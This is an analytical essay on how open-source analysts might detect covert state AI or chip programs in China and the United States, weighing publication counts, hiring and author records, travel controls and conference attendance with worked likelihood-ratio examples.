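By 2023, American laboratories no longer explained how they trained their best models, but according to the public record, Washington had not secretly taken over the work. An analyst in Beijing who reasoned as Flerov did in 1942 might have concluded that it had, because in both cases a few laboratories led an important new field, published quickly, and then stopped publishing on the subject that mattered most.

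The analyst had to consider an obvious commercial explanation that Flerov did not, because OpenAI was selling access to the model it declined to describe. The physicists Flerov was tracking had also stopped appearing in the journals altogether, while company researchers kept publishing other papers. And the results that DeepMind's scientists said the company withheld, such as comparisons that made Google look bad, matter more to Google's marketing than to national defense.

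The American companies' military connections were also fairly visible in the news. The NZ Herald article reports that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with OpenAI, and that the company issued its own description of the work. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) describes DeepMind's "very public fight" with its own staff over defense contracts.

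Suppose the analyst began with a 5% probability of a secret state project at these companies. Silence about training methods might follow in 90% of cases with such a project and, given the money at stake, in 80% of cases without one. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, and the probability rises only to 5.6%. (These numbers are invented, but commercial pressure makes any realistic ratio small.)

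A lack of published papers neither proves nor rules out a secret project. A classified team could work alongside a company's public business, and the public record cannot show that no such team exists. An analyst who inferred from missing papers only that the US government was working on AI would have been right, but the CIA and other American spy agencies openly use AI, so the missing papers weren't needed as evidence.

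A drop in publications would be more informative at an institution with nothing to sell than at a company. American military laboratories and Chinese state institutes both publish AI research. The 2023 survey gives a rough baseline for China. Peking University had 153 papers in five years, or about 31 a year, so a fall to 15 would be very unlikely by chance. The average Chinese institution had 3.9 papers in five years, and if papers arrive at random, it would publish nothing in 46% of years. Only a few dozen institutions publish enough on the subject for a drop to be informative.

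An analyst would still have to repeat the survey with the same standards, because different experts might accept fewer papers and create an apparent silence even if publication had not changed. The survey reports that its labor-intensive method cannot be sustained without more automation and institutional support.

### Why paper counts can mislead

A publication count gives equal weight to a paper that describes its full method and one that reports only test scores. OpenAI's GPT-4 report would add one to the company's total, just as the GPT-3 paper did. Analysts looking for secrecy therefore have to check what each paper leaves out, such as the model's size, training data or training procedure.

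Delays in publication are also hard to detect. Suppose a laboratory publishes 10 papers a month and starts holding 2 of them back for six months. In the first year it publishes 108 papers instead of 120, which looks like an ordinary fluctuation. The next year the total returns to 120, although the sensitive papers are still published six months late.

The total number of papers has also grown very quickly, from 1,206 in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024 at the five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied. A laboratory that published 60 papers in each of those years would have gone from 5% of the total to 0.5% without withholding anything. A fall in companies' share of papers can therefore partly reflect this growth.

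Companies also publish outside the venues that analysts count. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that the industry-funded share of papers at leading conferences declined after 2020, but cautions that this need not mean industry was doing less AI research. Some important company papers never go through peer review. A laboratory that moves its best work from conferences to preprints (papers posted before review) or to its own website will seem to be publishing less if the analyst only checks a conference database. Adding those sources solves this problem, but the analyst may then count the same work twice.

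Chinese scientists are also hard to track in English-language journals, which often give only a surname and initials. An analyst following a steel chemist, or a mathematician who moved into AI, may be unable to distinguish that person from the many others listed as "Zhu, S." The 2023 survey could not match 30% of first authors in English-language venues to their names in Chinese characters. A scientist who switches from Chinese to English journals can therefore seem to have stopped publishing.

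Access to Chinese databases is a larger problem, particularly because the security forces publish mostly in Chinese. In April 2023 CNKI suspended many foreign subscribers' access to some of its collections, including theses and conference proceedings. The 2023 survey did not cover the theses, though this was because Georgetown's library did not subscribe to them rather than because of the suspension. Its authors thought, judging by the titles, that theses might contain a higher proportion of relevant work than the journals did.

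When an institute's AI papers disappear from a database, an analyst can check whether the database has lost a whole collection by looking at unrelated subjects. If the institute's papers on surgery and soil vanish in the same month, the database has probably changed. If somebody removed only the sensitive AI papers from foreign view, the institute would seem to have stopped publishing on those subjects, even though researchers in China could still read the papers. The removal would show which subjects the authorities considered sensitive, as secrecy orders on patents do, but not that a new program had begun.

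The survey raised concerns about how governments would fill such gaps. It cited the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had overtaken them in long-range missiles, although the United States was ahead. According to the survey, a government unable to judge a rival's progress from open sources would very likely try to steal the information, which would drive still more research into secrecy.

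## Hiring, recruitment and the make-up of AI teams

When a researcher stops publishing, employment records sometimes show where that person has gone. An organization recruiting people with scarce skills has to tell them at least a little about itself, and the people it hires leave traces on career sites, in patents and in the author lists of later papers.

### How analysts connect the records

A job advertisement gives skills, rank, place and date, and sometimes a condition such as party membership or a security clearance. Career sites (LinkedIn in most countries, MaiMai in China) show where people worked before and when they moved. Author lists name the members of a team and occasionally explain what they did. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model sorts contributors by role and marks those who have left with an asterisk, so outsiders can track departures without checking career profiles.

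Recruitment schemes show what a sponsor is willing to pay for. *Brain-Computer Interface Systems, Qiyuan Lab, and the PRC's AI Push* (Matthew Gabriel Cazel Brazil, 2025) reports that Pengcheng Laboratory, a large state-funded laboratory in China, offered its most senior recruits from abroad 3 million yuan ($410,000) for research and 1 million yuan for moving. Such drives often require recruits to stay in China for at least three years.

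To connect these records, an analyst might take a name from a paper, find the person's past employers in earlier papers, search a career site for the current employer, and check a company register to see who owns it. An error at any step affects the later ones, and common Chinese names make errors likely.

In July 2026, a source told Reuters that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company with no website, was making deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits on chips, and had absorbed the team of a start-up called Yuliangsheng. According to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, corporate and recruitment records list both companies at the same Shanghai address. This supports the source's account, although unrelated companies can share a building. Without the source, few people would have thought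 to look up Aishengna.

### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, Hoover Institution at Stanford, 2025) is the most detailed public study of a Chinese AI team. Zegart and Johnston looked up the 223 names on DeepSeek's five main papers, published between January 2024 and early 2025, in OpenAlex, an open catalog of research. They found profiles for 211 people and past employers or universities for 201. OpenAlex takes those affiliations mostly from the addresses on a person's papers.

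Of the 201 researchers, 197 had been affiliated with a Chinese institution at some point, and 111 (55%) had only been affiliated with Chinese institutions. Forty-nine had been affiliated with an American institution, 31 of them for just one year, and only 15 had a current American affiliation. Thirty-one people co-wrote all five papers. Zegart and Johnston concluded that China can now train researchers of this quality at home, and that American universities had often trained the others before they returned to China.

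They also disputed the popular story that DeepSeek had succeeded with novices. The median author had 249 citations, compared with a median of 338 for the people credited on OpenAI's o1 model. The group of 31 had a median of 501.

Some of the affiliations look wrong. The 65 American institutions on the study's list include a charity for infants and toddlers, a fuel-cell company, several hospitals, and ORCID, which issues ID numbers to researchers. The study lists DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, among those who moved repeatedly between China and the United States, but published accounts put him at Zhejiang University and then in Chinese finance. The authors with long American careers, whom the study counts among the "most influential", include a Minghua Zhang with more than a decade at Stony Brook University, where an atmospheric scientist of that name has long taught. The most likely explanation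 is that OpenAlex merged people who share a name.

If some profiles merge the records of different people, the American share is probably too high. A single misattributed paper would give someone one year in the United States, which is what the study found for 31 of the 49. Merged profiles would also inflate the citation counts. The method also misses some time abroad, since someone who took a master's degree in California and published nothing there would not be counted. These errors would not change the finding that most of the team came up through Chinese institutions, but they might change the exact percentages.

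Zegart and Johnston's sample cannot show what share of Chinese researchers leave the United States, because it includes only people who had written papers for a Chinese company. Almost everyone in it who had trained in America must therefore have come back, and their Chinese classmates who stayed at Google or Stanford are missing.

In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published a follow-up by the same two researchers, covering seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, a slightly smaller share than before. The median author's citations had risen from 249 to 681, partly because so many people cited DeepSeek's 2025 work. The number of people credited on every paper was still 31. Anyone on all seven papers was also on the first five, so these should be the same 31 people, unless the stricter rules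 for inclusion changed the earlier count. This is only mild evidence that nobody had quietly moved DeepSeek's core staff to other work, because author lists can credit people who have left.

Neither study gives much evidence about state direction. In the first, 53 authors had links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences or one of its institutes, but a Chinese company hiring AI researchers would probably employ many people with such links anyway. Nobody has run the same count for Alibaba or for a Chinese game developer. If their staff have similar backgrounds, links to the Academy are almost no evidence of state direction (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

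### Where leading researchers work

To judge whether specialists are gathering somewhere unusual, an analyst needs to know where they normally work. The latest figures are in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published on 23 September 2026. They tracked researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and recorded where each worked the following year.

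According to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, the share working in China rose from 27.1% for the 2022 conference to 40.6% for 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* gives the numbers behind the shares:

| | 2022 conference | 2025 conference |
|---|---|---|
| Authors at NeurIPS | 9,617 | 25,677 |
| Authors whose careers Ma and Yang tracked | 3,153 | 10,280 |
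| Tracked authors with a first degree from China | 1,460 | 5,903 |
| Share of those now working in China | 57% | 69% |
| Tracked authors with a first degree from the United States | 623 | 1,369 |

The American share fell even though the number of tracked researchers working in the United States grew, from about 1,460 after the 2022 conference to about 3,500 after the 2025 one, as estimated from the percentages. Much of China's gain came from the fourfold rise in authors with Chinese first degrees. Of the tracked researchers now working in China, 97% earned their first degree there.

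Chinese researchers already in the United States have mostly stayed. Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the long-term stay rate of Chinese PhD students at around 90% historically and found that the United States was still good at keeping top AI researchers but weaker at attracting them, since more Chinese researchers now seem never to come. A doctoral student in Texas quoted in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* guessed that 70% of the AI researchers around him stay and 30% go back. Some of those who leave are prominent, such as Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at Tencent, a Chinese internet company.

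These trends cause more false alarms. Ten years ago, a dozen specialists returning from American laboratories to join one Chinese employer would have been remarkable, but now it may be an ordinary hiring round.

The Carnegie method is also poorly suited to detecting a covert program. Ma and Yang could track only authors with structured public profiles of their education and current jobs, about 40% of those at the 2025 conference. A scientist who joined a secret laboratory and deleted their profile would fall into the other 60%, along with thousands of people who never made one.

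### Two state laboratories in Beijing

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) openly pursues general AI. CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* describes it as a state-backed institute, created in late 2020, with no other mission. Its director, Zhu Songchun, worked on computer vision at the University of California, Los Angeles, before returning to China. In statements to state bodies, he has compared the project's strategic importance to that of "two bombs, one satellite", China's Cold War program to build nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite.

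BIGAI's premises can hold a staff of 1,000, but its actual headcount could be very different. It works closely with Peking and Tsinghua universities and has recruited about 30 leading scientists educated at American and British universities, several of whom trained under US government programs.

Zhu's comparison with the bomb should also be discounted somewhat, because he made it to the people who could fund him. He rejects large language models as misguided and too expensive, and his institute has not been trying to build a rival to ChatGPT. He wants machines to learn common sense from small amounts of data. An analyst who read only the comparison would judge the state's ambition roughly correctly but could be quite wrong about the technology.

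Qiyuan Lab, also in Beijing, is harder to interpret. Its director, Liao Xiangke, is a major general in the People's Liberation Army and an expert in machine learning. He also oversees the Tianhe supercomputers at the National University of Defense Technology. The lab's page on Liepin, a Chinese recruitment site, lists 1,000 to 2,000 staff. The lab's mission statement includes the phrase "reflecting the national will".

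Matthew Brazil reconstructed much of its research from job advertisements. In early 2023 it set up a department for "bio-intelligence". Between June 2022 and February 2025 it advertised for neuroimaging specialists, biologists with computing skills and people to process experimental data. By March 2025 it was advertising for interns to work on brain-computer interfaces and a supervisor for an animal-testing facility. Because an animal facility is expensive and has few uses in ordinary software research, the advertisement for a supervisor is better evidence of laboratory work on living brains than a dozen advertisements for programmers would be.

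An analyst with only the job advertisements might have taken Qiyuan for a neuroscience institute, yet in November 2024 Liao told a conference that the lab's main focus was large language models. The advertisements and Liao's statement can both be true, because advertisements show where an organization is short of people, which is often its newest department. Well-staffed teams with no vacancies do not appear in them.

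On MaiMai, only a few people mention having worked at the lab, most of them former interns or personnel officers. If even one in twenty of its staff named their employer, there should be 50 to 100 profiles. The gap suggests a rule against naming the lab, which would also keep headhunters away. Matthew Brazil thinks some of the work may be sensitive. His article doesn't count profiles at comparable civilian laboratories such as Pengcheng, an obvious check that would take an afternoon.

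The state does not hide that Qiyuan exists, so it is not a covert program as defined here. It has a recruitment page, and its director gives speeches. Outsiders do not know how much of its work is for the military or how good that work is. The general in charge is strong evidence of a military connection, and the missing profiles add little to that evidence.

### How the secret chip project came to light

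China's project to build an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine is the best recent example of a state hiding its specialists. It is a chip-making project rather than an AI program, despite the headline of Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025). But the most advanced AI chips are made with these machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells, and American pressure has kept it from selling any to China.

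Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) described a prototype chipmaking machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. A team of former ASML engineers had finished it in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. It produced extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted it to make chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

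A person familiar with one veteran engineer's recruitment told Reuters that he received a generous signing bonus and, to his surprise, an identity card in a false name. Inside the building, the person said, he recognized former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases, and he was told to call them by those names. A second person separately confirmed that recruits got false identity cards to hide who they were from other workers in the building.

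Insiders, rather than hiring patterns, exposed the project. Two people with knowledge of it disclosed the prototype's existence, location, date and state of progress, and other sources described Huawei's role and the recruitment. Public records supported their accounts. Government policy documents showed a drive, begun in 2019, to bring chip experts home with signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Patent records showed that the team of Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light-source technology, had filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. An optics institute in Changchun had advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers.

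An outsider could have found all of these records before the story appeared. They would have shown that China was working hard on EUV, which was already fairly clear from its public goal of making its own chips. Asia Times (2025) reports that Chinese media name Lin as the leader of one of two teams developing light sources, though it places him at Beihang University in Beijing and Reuters places him at an institute in Shanghai. None of this showed that China had a prototype filling most of a factory floor. In April 2025, when the machine was already running, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology.

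Few people would have noticed that the recruits were gone, because many had recently retired. Retired engineers commonly stop attending meetings and updating their profiles whether or not they have been recruited, so their silence has a likelihood ratio near 1. European privacy law also limits ASML's ability to track former employees. The company did have one possible warning, since two of its current employees told Reuters that Huawei recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020. A cluster of such approaches to people who knew the same machine would have been a better sign than anything on a career site.

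The details call for some caution because the sources are anonymous and neither the Chinese authorities nor Huawei responded to Reuters. Semafor took its report of the false names from the Reuters investigation, so it is not a second source for them. In July 2026, a Reuters story carried by The Standard as *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* still described the prototype as years from production.

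It is unclear how much the project owes to its people. Reuters' sources said that reverse-engineering would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans, but they also described parts salvaged from older machines. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, report that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML it suspected that one of its EUV machines had reached China. If the suspicion is correct, tracking personnel alone would have missed an important part of the project.

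### Clearances, commissions and federal hiring in the United States

Some American AI companies advertise jobs that require a security clearance, the government's permission to see classified information. A federal agency, or a contractor already approved for classified work, must sponsor each application. An advertisement that asks for an active clearance therefore shows that the company has a customer for classified work or expects one.

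OpenAI and Anthropic have both advertised such posts, typically for engineers who install and adapt the companies' models for government users. This is unsurprising, since in June 2025 Anthropic announced models made for national-security agencies and the Pentagon announced its contract with OpenAI.

The kind of job that requires a security clearance is better evidence of a secret state project than the number of cleared jobs a company advertises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of companies with a secret state project advertise cleared posts for installing software, and so do 75% of comparable companies that only sell to the government. The ratio is 1.2, so such an advertisement raises a 5% starting estimate that a company has a secret project to about 6%. If 30% of companies with a secret project advertise cleared posts for researchers who train new models, and only 2% of the others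 do, the ratio is 15 and the estimate rises from 5% to 44%. A careful program would avoid placing the second kind of advertisement, and could instead get its existing researchers cleared without telling anyone.

Analysts also treat military rank as a sign on both sides. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve, in a unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, a data company with large defense contracts; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, chief product officer of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer.

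A general at the head of Qiyuan Lab is stronger evidence of military control than a lieutenant colonel in the management of OpenAI, because the two have different employers. Liao holds a senior post at a military university and runs a state-funded laboratory. The four Americans kept their company careers and advise the Army part-time, and the Army publicized their swearing-in. Their commissions are good evidence that the Army wants help from these companies, but poor evidence that it directs the companies' research.

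The appointment of Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, to OpenAI's board in June 2024 should be read the same way. Retired intelligence chiefs join many boards, so his appointment made a close relationship with the government only somewhat more likely and provided little evidence of secret work.

The US government has also run its own hiring drives. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI started a "talent surge" that brought more than 200 AI specialists into federal agencies by the following summer. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced the US Tech Force, which was to place about 1,000 technologists in agencies for two years, with private companies as partners.

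The Tech Force is recruiting as many people as BIGAI has room for, but it spreads them over many departments to work on things like data and software. A foreign analyst who saw only the profiles of young engineers leaving technology companies for government might suspect that they were staffing a laboratory. The recruits' assignments are a better guide to the program's purpose than their number, and a list of those assignments would quickly show whether the analyst was right.

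### Meta's recruitment in the summer of 2025

In the same month as the Army commissions, Meta began hiring for a new superintelligence team. Mark Zuckerberg himself approached researchers at rival companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which Bosworth called an exaggeration. Meta also paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of the team. An internal memo dated 30 June listed 11 recruits from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

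This could have looked sinister from Beijing. Scarce specialists were leaving several companies at once for one small group at Meta, whose chief technology officer had just become an Army officer. Scale AI had defense contracts, and in May Meta had announced that it would develop headsets for soldiers with Anduril, a weapons company. Someone who already believed in a secret American program could have taken these facts as confirmation.

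All of them have the same commercial explanation. Meta's Llama 4 model had disappointed in April, the company had fallen behind its rivals, and it had the money to catch up by hiring. It would probably have hired in the same way without any interest from the Pentagon.

Set beside the Shenzhen project, the early signs are alike, and the later ones are not:

| | China's EUV project | Meta's superintelligence team |
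|---|---|---|
| Source of recruits | ASML, including recently retired engineers | Rival AI companies |
| Inducement | Signing bonuses, housing subsidies | Very large pay packages |
| Recruits' names | False names inside the building | In the press within days |
| How outsiders learned | Insiders spoke to reporters, years after recruitment began | Leaks, rivals' complaints and the company's own announcements |
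| Departures | None reported | Several within weeks, two of them back to OpenAI |

Researchers who can leave after a month and return to a competitor are unlikely to have been told state secrets. Departures are harder to interpret in China, because the state also restricts travel by some AI researchers at private companies.

The make-up of the team at Meta's new laboratory is even better evidence that it was not a secret American program. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*, citing The Economist, reports that half the laboratory's staff were Chinese. The United States normally gives security clearances only to its own citizens. Some of these researchers may have become citizens, but a secret program that could choose from the whole field would be unlikely to start by hiring so many people it would struggle to clear.

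## Travel controls and absence from AI conferences

Some researchers at private Chinese AI companies now need the government's permission to go abroad. If they stop attending foreign conferences, they may be doing secret work, but the permission rule, a refused visa or an expensive flight could also have kept them at home.

### How China extended its controls

China has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and senior executives of state-owned companies, who often have to hand their passports to their employer. Since 2025 it has extended such controls to private AI companies:

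| Reported or published | Control | Whom it covers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Advice to avoid the United States | Leading AI founders and researchers | Wall Street Journal report |
| March 2026 | Ban on leaving China | Two co-founders of the start-up Manus | Financial Times report |
| May 2026 | Approval before any foreign trip | Selected people at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek | Bloomberg, unnamed sources |
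| 31 July 2026 (in force from 15 September) | Power to stop people leaving if they broke technology-export rules | Any Chinese citizen | Published regulation |
| 28 September 2026 | Approval before any foreign trip | Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives | Bloomberg, unnamed sources |
| October 2026 | Longer list of technologies under export control | Companies and people who transfer them | Published draft |

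The 2025 advice was not a ban. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving* gives the reasons as data leaks, theft of technology and poaching. Some engineers at private companies also had to report foreign trips to the authorities but generally did not need approval.

*China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg story published in The Straits Times, revealed the stricter rule. Government agencies had told certain founders, researchers and executives that they needed approval before going abroad. In September, Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that some of their relatives also needed approval, even for short trips. Officials had already notified several people and planned to add more over time.

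Both stories rely on anonymous sources. The industry ministry did not answer Bloomberg's questions for either story, and Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer them in May. Many other outlets covered the rule, but those that repeated Bloomberg's account do not independently confirm it.

The regulation that took effect in September is separate from the approval rule. Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), shows that the commerce ministry and other central departments may stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken technology export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The regulation sets no time limit on these bans, and the authorities need not tell people they are banned if doing so could affect national security.

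Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers who analyzed the regulation for companies, conclude that it creates no new exit-approval system and that nobody may be stopped from leaving solely because of their job or employer. If they are right, the approval rule for staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek must have some other basis, which the government has not made public.

China's immigration administration told the state newspaper Global Times that the new exit-entry rules would not affect ordinary business and study trips (*New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities*, 2026). Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore was less sure, telling AFP that outsiders would learn how China applied its broad powers only once there were cases (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Hamamoto, a columnist for a company that sells export-control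 software, had found no reported case by 6 November (*China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15*, 2026).

A new draft of China's export-control list could widen the regulation's reach. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft would add 23 AI technologies. It covers the weights and source code of models above certain thresholds, but not technology already open-source. An engineer who shared a restricted model's code abroad could then break an export rule and become liable to an exit ban. The Russian technology site CNews, citing a Reuters source, reports that the government may adopt the list before the end of 2026.

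### What the approval list would reveal

According to Bloomberg's sources, officials decide whom the approval rule covers by judging each person's importance to the country, rather than only by rank or employer. The full list would therefore be a good guide to whom the Chinese state values in AI. It would include people whom a survey of papers misses, such as founders who no longer publish, and might show which of several rival companies officials consider most important.

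Outsiders know two company names and a few broad roles from the list, but not how many people need approval or what they work on. The inclusion of chip executives' families suggests that officials see chips and AI as parts of the same problem.

Even the full list would not show that the state directs anyone's research. Officials might keep an engineer in China because her company's models are valuable, but let the company decide what she works on. Controlling travel gives the state power over the company's staff, but a national AI program also needs some control over their work.

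### Leaks, poaching and Manus

Bloomberg's sources said a key aim of the restrictions was to prevent technology leaks. Poaching is a somewhat different worry, because an engineer who takes a job in California leaves her Chinese employer even if she reveals nothing. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was not surprised by the restrictions, given the "sport star salaries" on offer in the United States.

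Extending travel controls to families fits a fear of poaching better than a fear of leaks. A researcher traveling alone can still give away secrets, but is much less likely to emigrate if their spouse and children cannot follow.

Manus gave Beijing a concrete example of AI technology and talent leaving China. The company, which makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore, and Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion. Herald Business' *China tightens exit rules to curb technology and talent outflows* says the Chinese authorities reportedly barred two of its co-founders from leaving China while they reviewed the deal, and then blocked it. Because these exit bans concerned a commercial sale, they are not evidence of secret research.

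The Manus affair cannot have started the wider policy, because officials were advising AI leaders to avoid the United States a year before the reported bans. Bloomberg's sources said the approval rule was not necessarily linked to Manus. The affair may still have sped up the move from advising against travel to requiring approval, since Bloomberg also reports that the deal made officials more afraid of losing people and technology.

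The known details fit protection against leaks and poaching better than a covert program, although they do not rule out a secret team among the people covered. A covert program would give the state another reason to keep researchers at home, but a state hiding one would be unwise to send notices to well-known founders and executives at competing companies, some of whom were likely to talk. It would also need working researchers more than chief executives.

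China's older travel controls covered nuclear scientists, whose work was often secret, and managers of state companies, whose work mostly was not. A government that already restricted both groups would probably have restricted valuable AI staff with or without a covert program, so the rule on AI staff is weak evidence of one, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

### Papers accepted and people present

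A count of Chinese participants at each major conference would help show whether the controls keep people away, but organizers usually publish only totals. NeurIPS (2025) reported about 26,400 registrants for its December 2025 meeting, with about 24,500 in San Diego, 463 in Mexico City and 2,366 online. These parts add up to more than the total, so the figures are rough. No count by country seems to be public.

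Even an accurate attendance total can reflect the venue's capacity as much as demand. The previous year's meeting, in Vancouver, had 16,777 in-person attendees, and NeurIPS (2024) noted that a registration lottery had kept the number from rising further. Someone absent from that meeting may simply have lost the lottery.

Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 12,046 authors from China and 9,058 from the United States. These figures are a poor measure of attendance, because a paper with ten authors may need only one of them to present it.

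Chinese companies were still taking part in NeurIPS 2025, about nine months after the reported advice to avoid the United States. According to AI World, researchers from Alibaba's Qwen team led one of the three best papers. KrASIA describes recruiting booths that Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou ran at NeurIPS, apparently in the same year. The people at those booths may already have lived in America, so their presence does not show that anyone ignored the advice.

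Individual absences are easier to check. Poster sessions at the Sydney site of NeurIPS 2026 are in person only, so someone has to stand beside each poster. But if a co-author from a foreign university does that, nobody would notice that the company's own researcher had stayed home.

### Visas, costs and the 2026 boycott

Jiang reported in *NeurIPS, the 'AI Olympics', gets new hurdles in Canada* that some Chinese researchers could not get visas for NeurIPS 2024, even though Chinese researchers and companies made up a larger share of the meeting than before.

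Cost is another ordinary cause of absence, and it affects students far more than senior staff at Alibaba. NeurIPS (2026) offers some applicants free registration and accommodation but does not pay for flights. The host city affects both visas and fares, so a conference that moves may lose participants from one country and gain them from another.

Unlike the approval rule, the March 2026 dispute over sanctions is well documented, because the NeurIPS organizers published the policy and then withdrew it. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) dates the start to 23 March, when the NeurIPS Foundation issued a handbook that tied submissions to US sanctions. The policy affected Chinese companies such as Huawei, SenseTime and Megvii. Two days later the China Computer Federation, a professional body, urged Chinese researchers not to submit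 papers or help the conference.

The China Association for Science and Technology then stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS and redirected the money to conferences in China, according to StratNews Global's *China Science Body Boycotts Top AI Conference*. On 27 March NeurIPS reversed its policy, called it an error and apologized, as Baptista reported for Reuters.

The damage continued after the policy ended. In April, The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported that some Chinese scientists had refused to help oversee paper reviews. AcademicJobs' *CAST Halts NeurIPS 2026 Funding for Chinese Scholars Over US Sanctions Clash* (2026), a weaker source, quotes the association as saying that it would not count NeurIPS 2026 papers as achievements in its own projects. Some researchers outside China joined the protest. The Transmitter reports that Tan Zhi Xuan,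 a computer scientist in Singapore, refused to review papers although the sanctions did not affect her.

NeurIPS 2026 will take place in December, so Chinese attendance is not yet known. Comparison with earlier years will be difficult because the meeting is split between three cities, with 48 of its 102 workshops assigned to Sydney, 28 to Paris and 26 to Atlanta (NeurIPS, 2026). Chinese researchers can avoid the US visa process by going to Sydney or Paris, so low Chinese attendance in Atlanta would be very weak evidence of travel controls.

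Attendance by company staff is a better test of the approval rule, because Alibaba and DeepSeek can presumably pay for their own flights and should be much less affected than university researchers by the loss of association money. If NeurIPS accepted their papers as usual but none of their China-based staff appeared in any of the three cities, the approval rule would be the most likely reason. If papers from Chinese universities also fell sharply, the boycott would be the more likely cause of that drop.

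### A shortfall in Nashville

The 2025 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), a leading meeting on image analysis, shows how hard it is to interpret a single drop in attendance. It opened in Nashville on 11 June, about three months after the reported advice to avoid the United States. CVPR's *Save the Date* had advertised more than 12,000 attendees, but CVPR (2025) reported 9,375 registrants from 75 countries and regions, a shortfall of at least 2,625 people, or 22%. Submissions, however, had risen by 13%.

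First, it is unclear whether attendance dropped. The larger figure comes from an advertisement, and organizers have reason to be optimistic. The two figures may also count online participants differently. A final count from 2024, made in the same way, would show whether attendance fell.

The Chinese advice was aimed at leading founders and researchers, so it could explain only a small part of a shortfall that large. If 200 people stayed away from Nashville because of it, they would account for less than 8% of the missing attendees. American policy may have discouraged more people. Two weeks before the conference, the US government announced that it would revoke the visas of some Chinese students. Nashville may also have been less convenient for people flying from Asia.

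The useful comparison is with a conference outside the United States. The International Conference on Learning Representations met in Singapore in April 2025, after the reported advice. The possible causes should have left different traces in the two cities (these are rough judgments, not measurements):

| Cause | Chinese attendance in Nashville | Chinese attendance in Singapore | Papers at later conferences |
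|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to avoid the United States | Lower among leading figures | Normal | Normal |
| US visa problems | Lower, especially among students | Normal | Normal |
| High cost of the American trip | Lower, especially among students | Normal or higher | Normal |
| Covert program | Lower for one team or subject | Lower for the same team or subject | Fewer on that subject |

Separating these causes would require registration data by country and employer for both conferences and for the year before. Records of invitation letters and visa refusals would help distinguish visa problems from Chinese policy, as would participants' seniority, since the advice went to leading figures.

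Lists of accepted papers are easier to collect than attendance records. *The World At CVPR 2025* (timozen, 2025) used a language model to match the affiliations on CVPR papers to countries and cities. Such a list can show which laboratories kept publishing, but not who traveled. If Chinese attendance fell in Nashville but not in Singapore, a secret project would be an unlikely cause, because it would have kept its staff away from both.

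This comparison became less useful when China began to require approval for all foreign trips, because either the approval rule or a covert program could now lower attendance in Singapore. Later papers are now the better test, since the approval rule doesn't stop people from publishing and a secret project probably would.

### When everyone stays at home

A blanket travel control weakens the evidence from one person's absence because it also keeps away people who have not joined a covert program. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regular speaker who joins a covert program misses a conference 90% of the time, and one who does not join misses it 15% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 6, so an absence raises a 5% estimate that the speaker has joined a program to 24%.

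Suppose the state refuses permission for half the trips each group would otherwise have made. Speakers in the program then miss the conference 95% of the time, and the others miss it 57.5% of the time. The ratio of these rates falls to about 1.7, so an absence raises the estimated probability that a speaker is in the program only to 8%.

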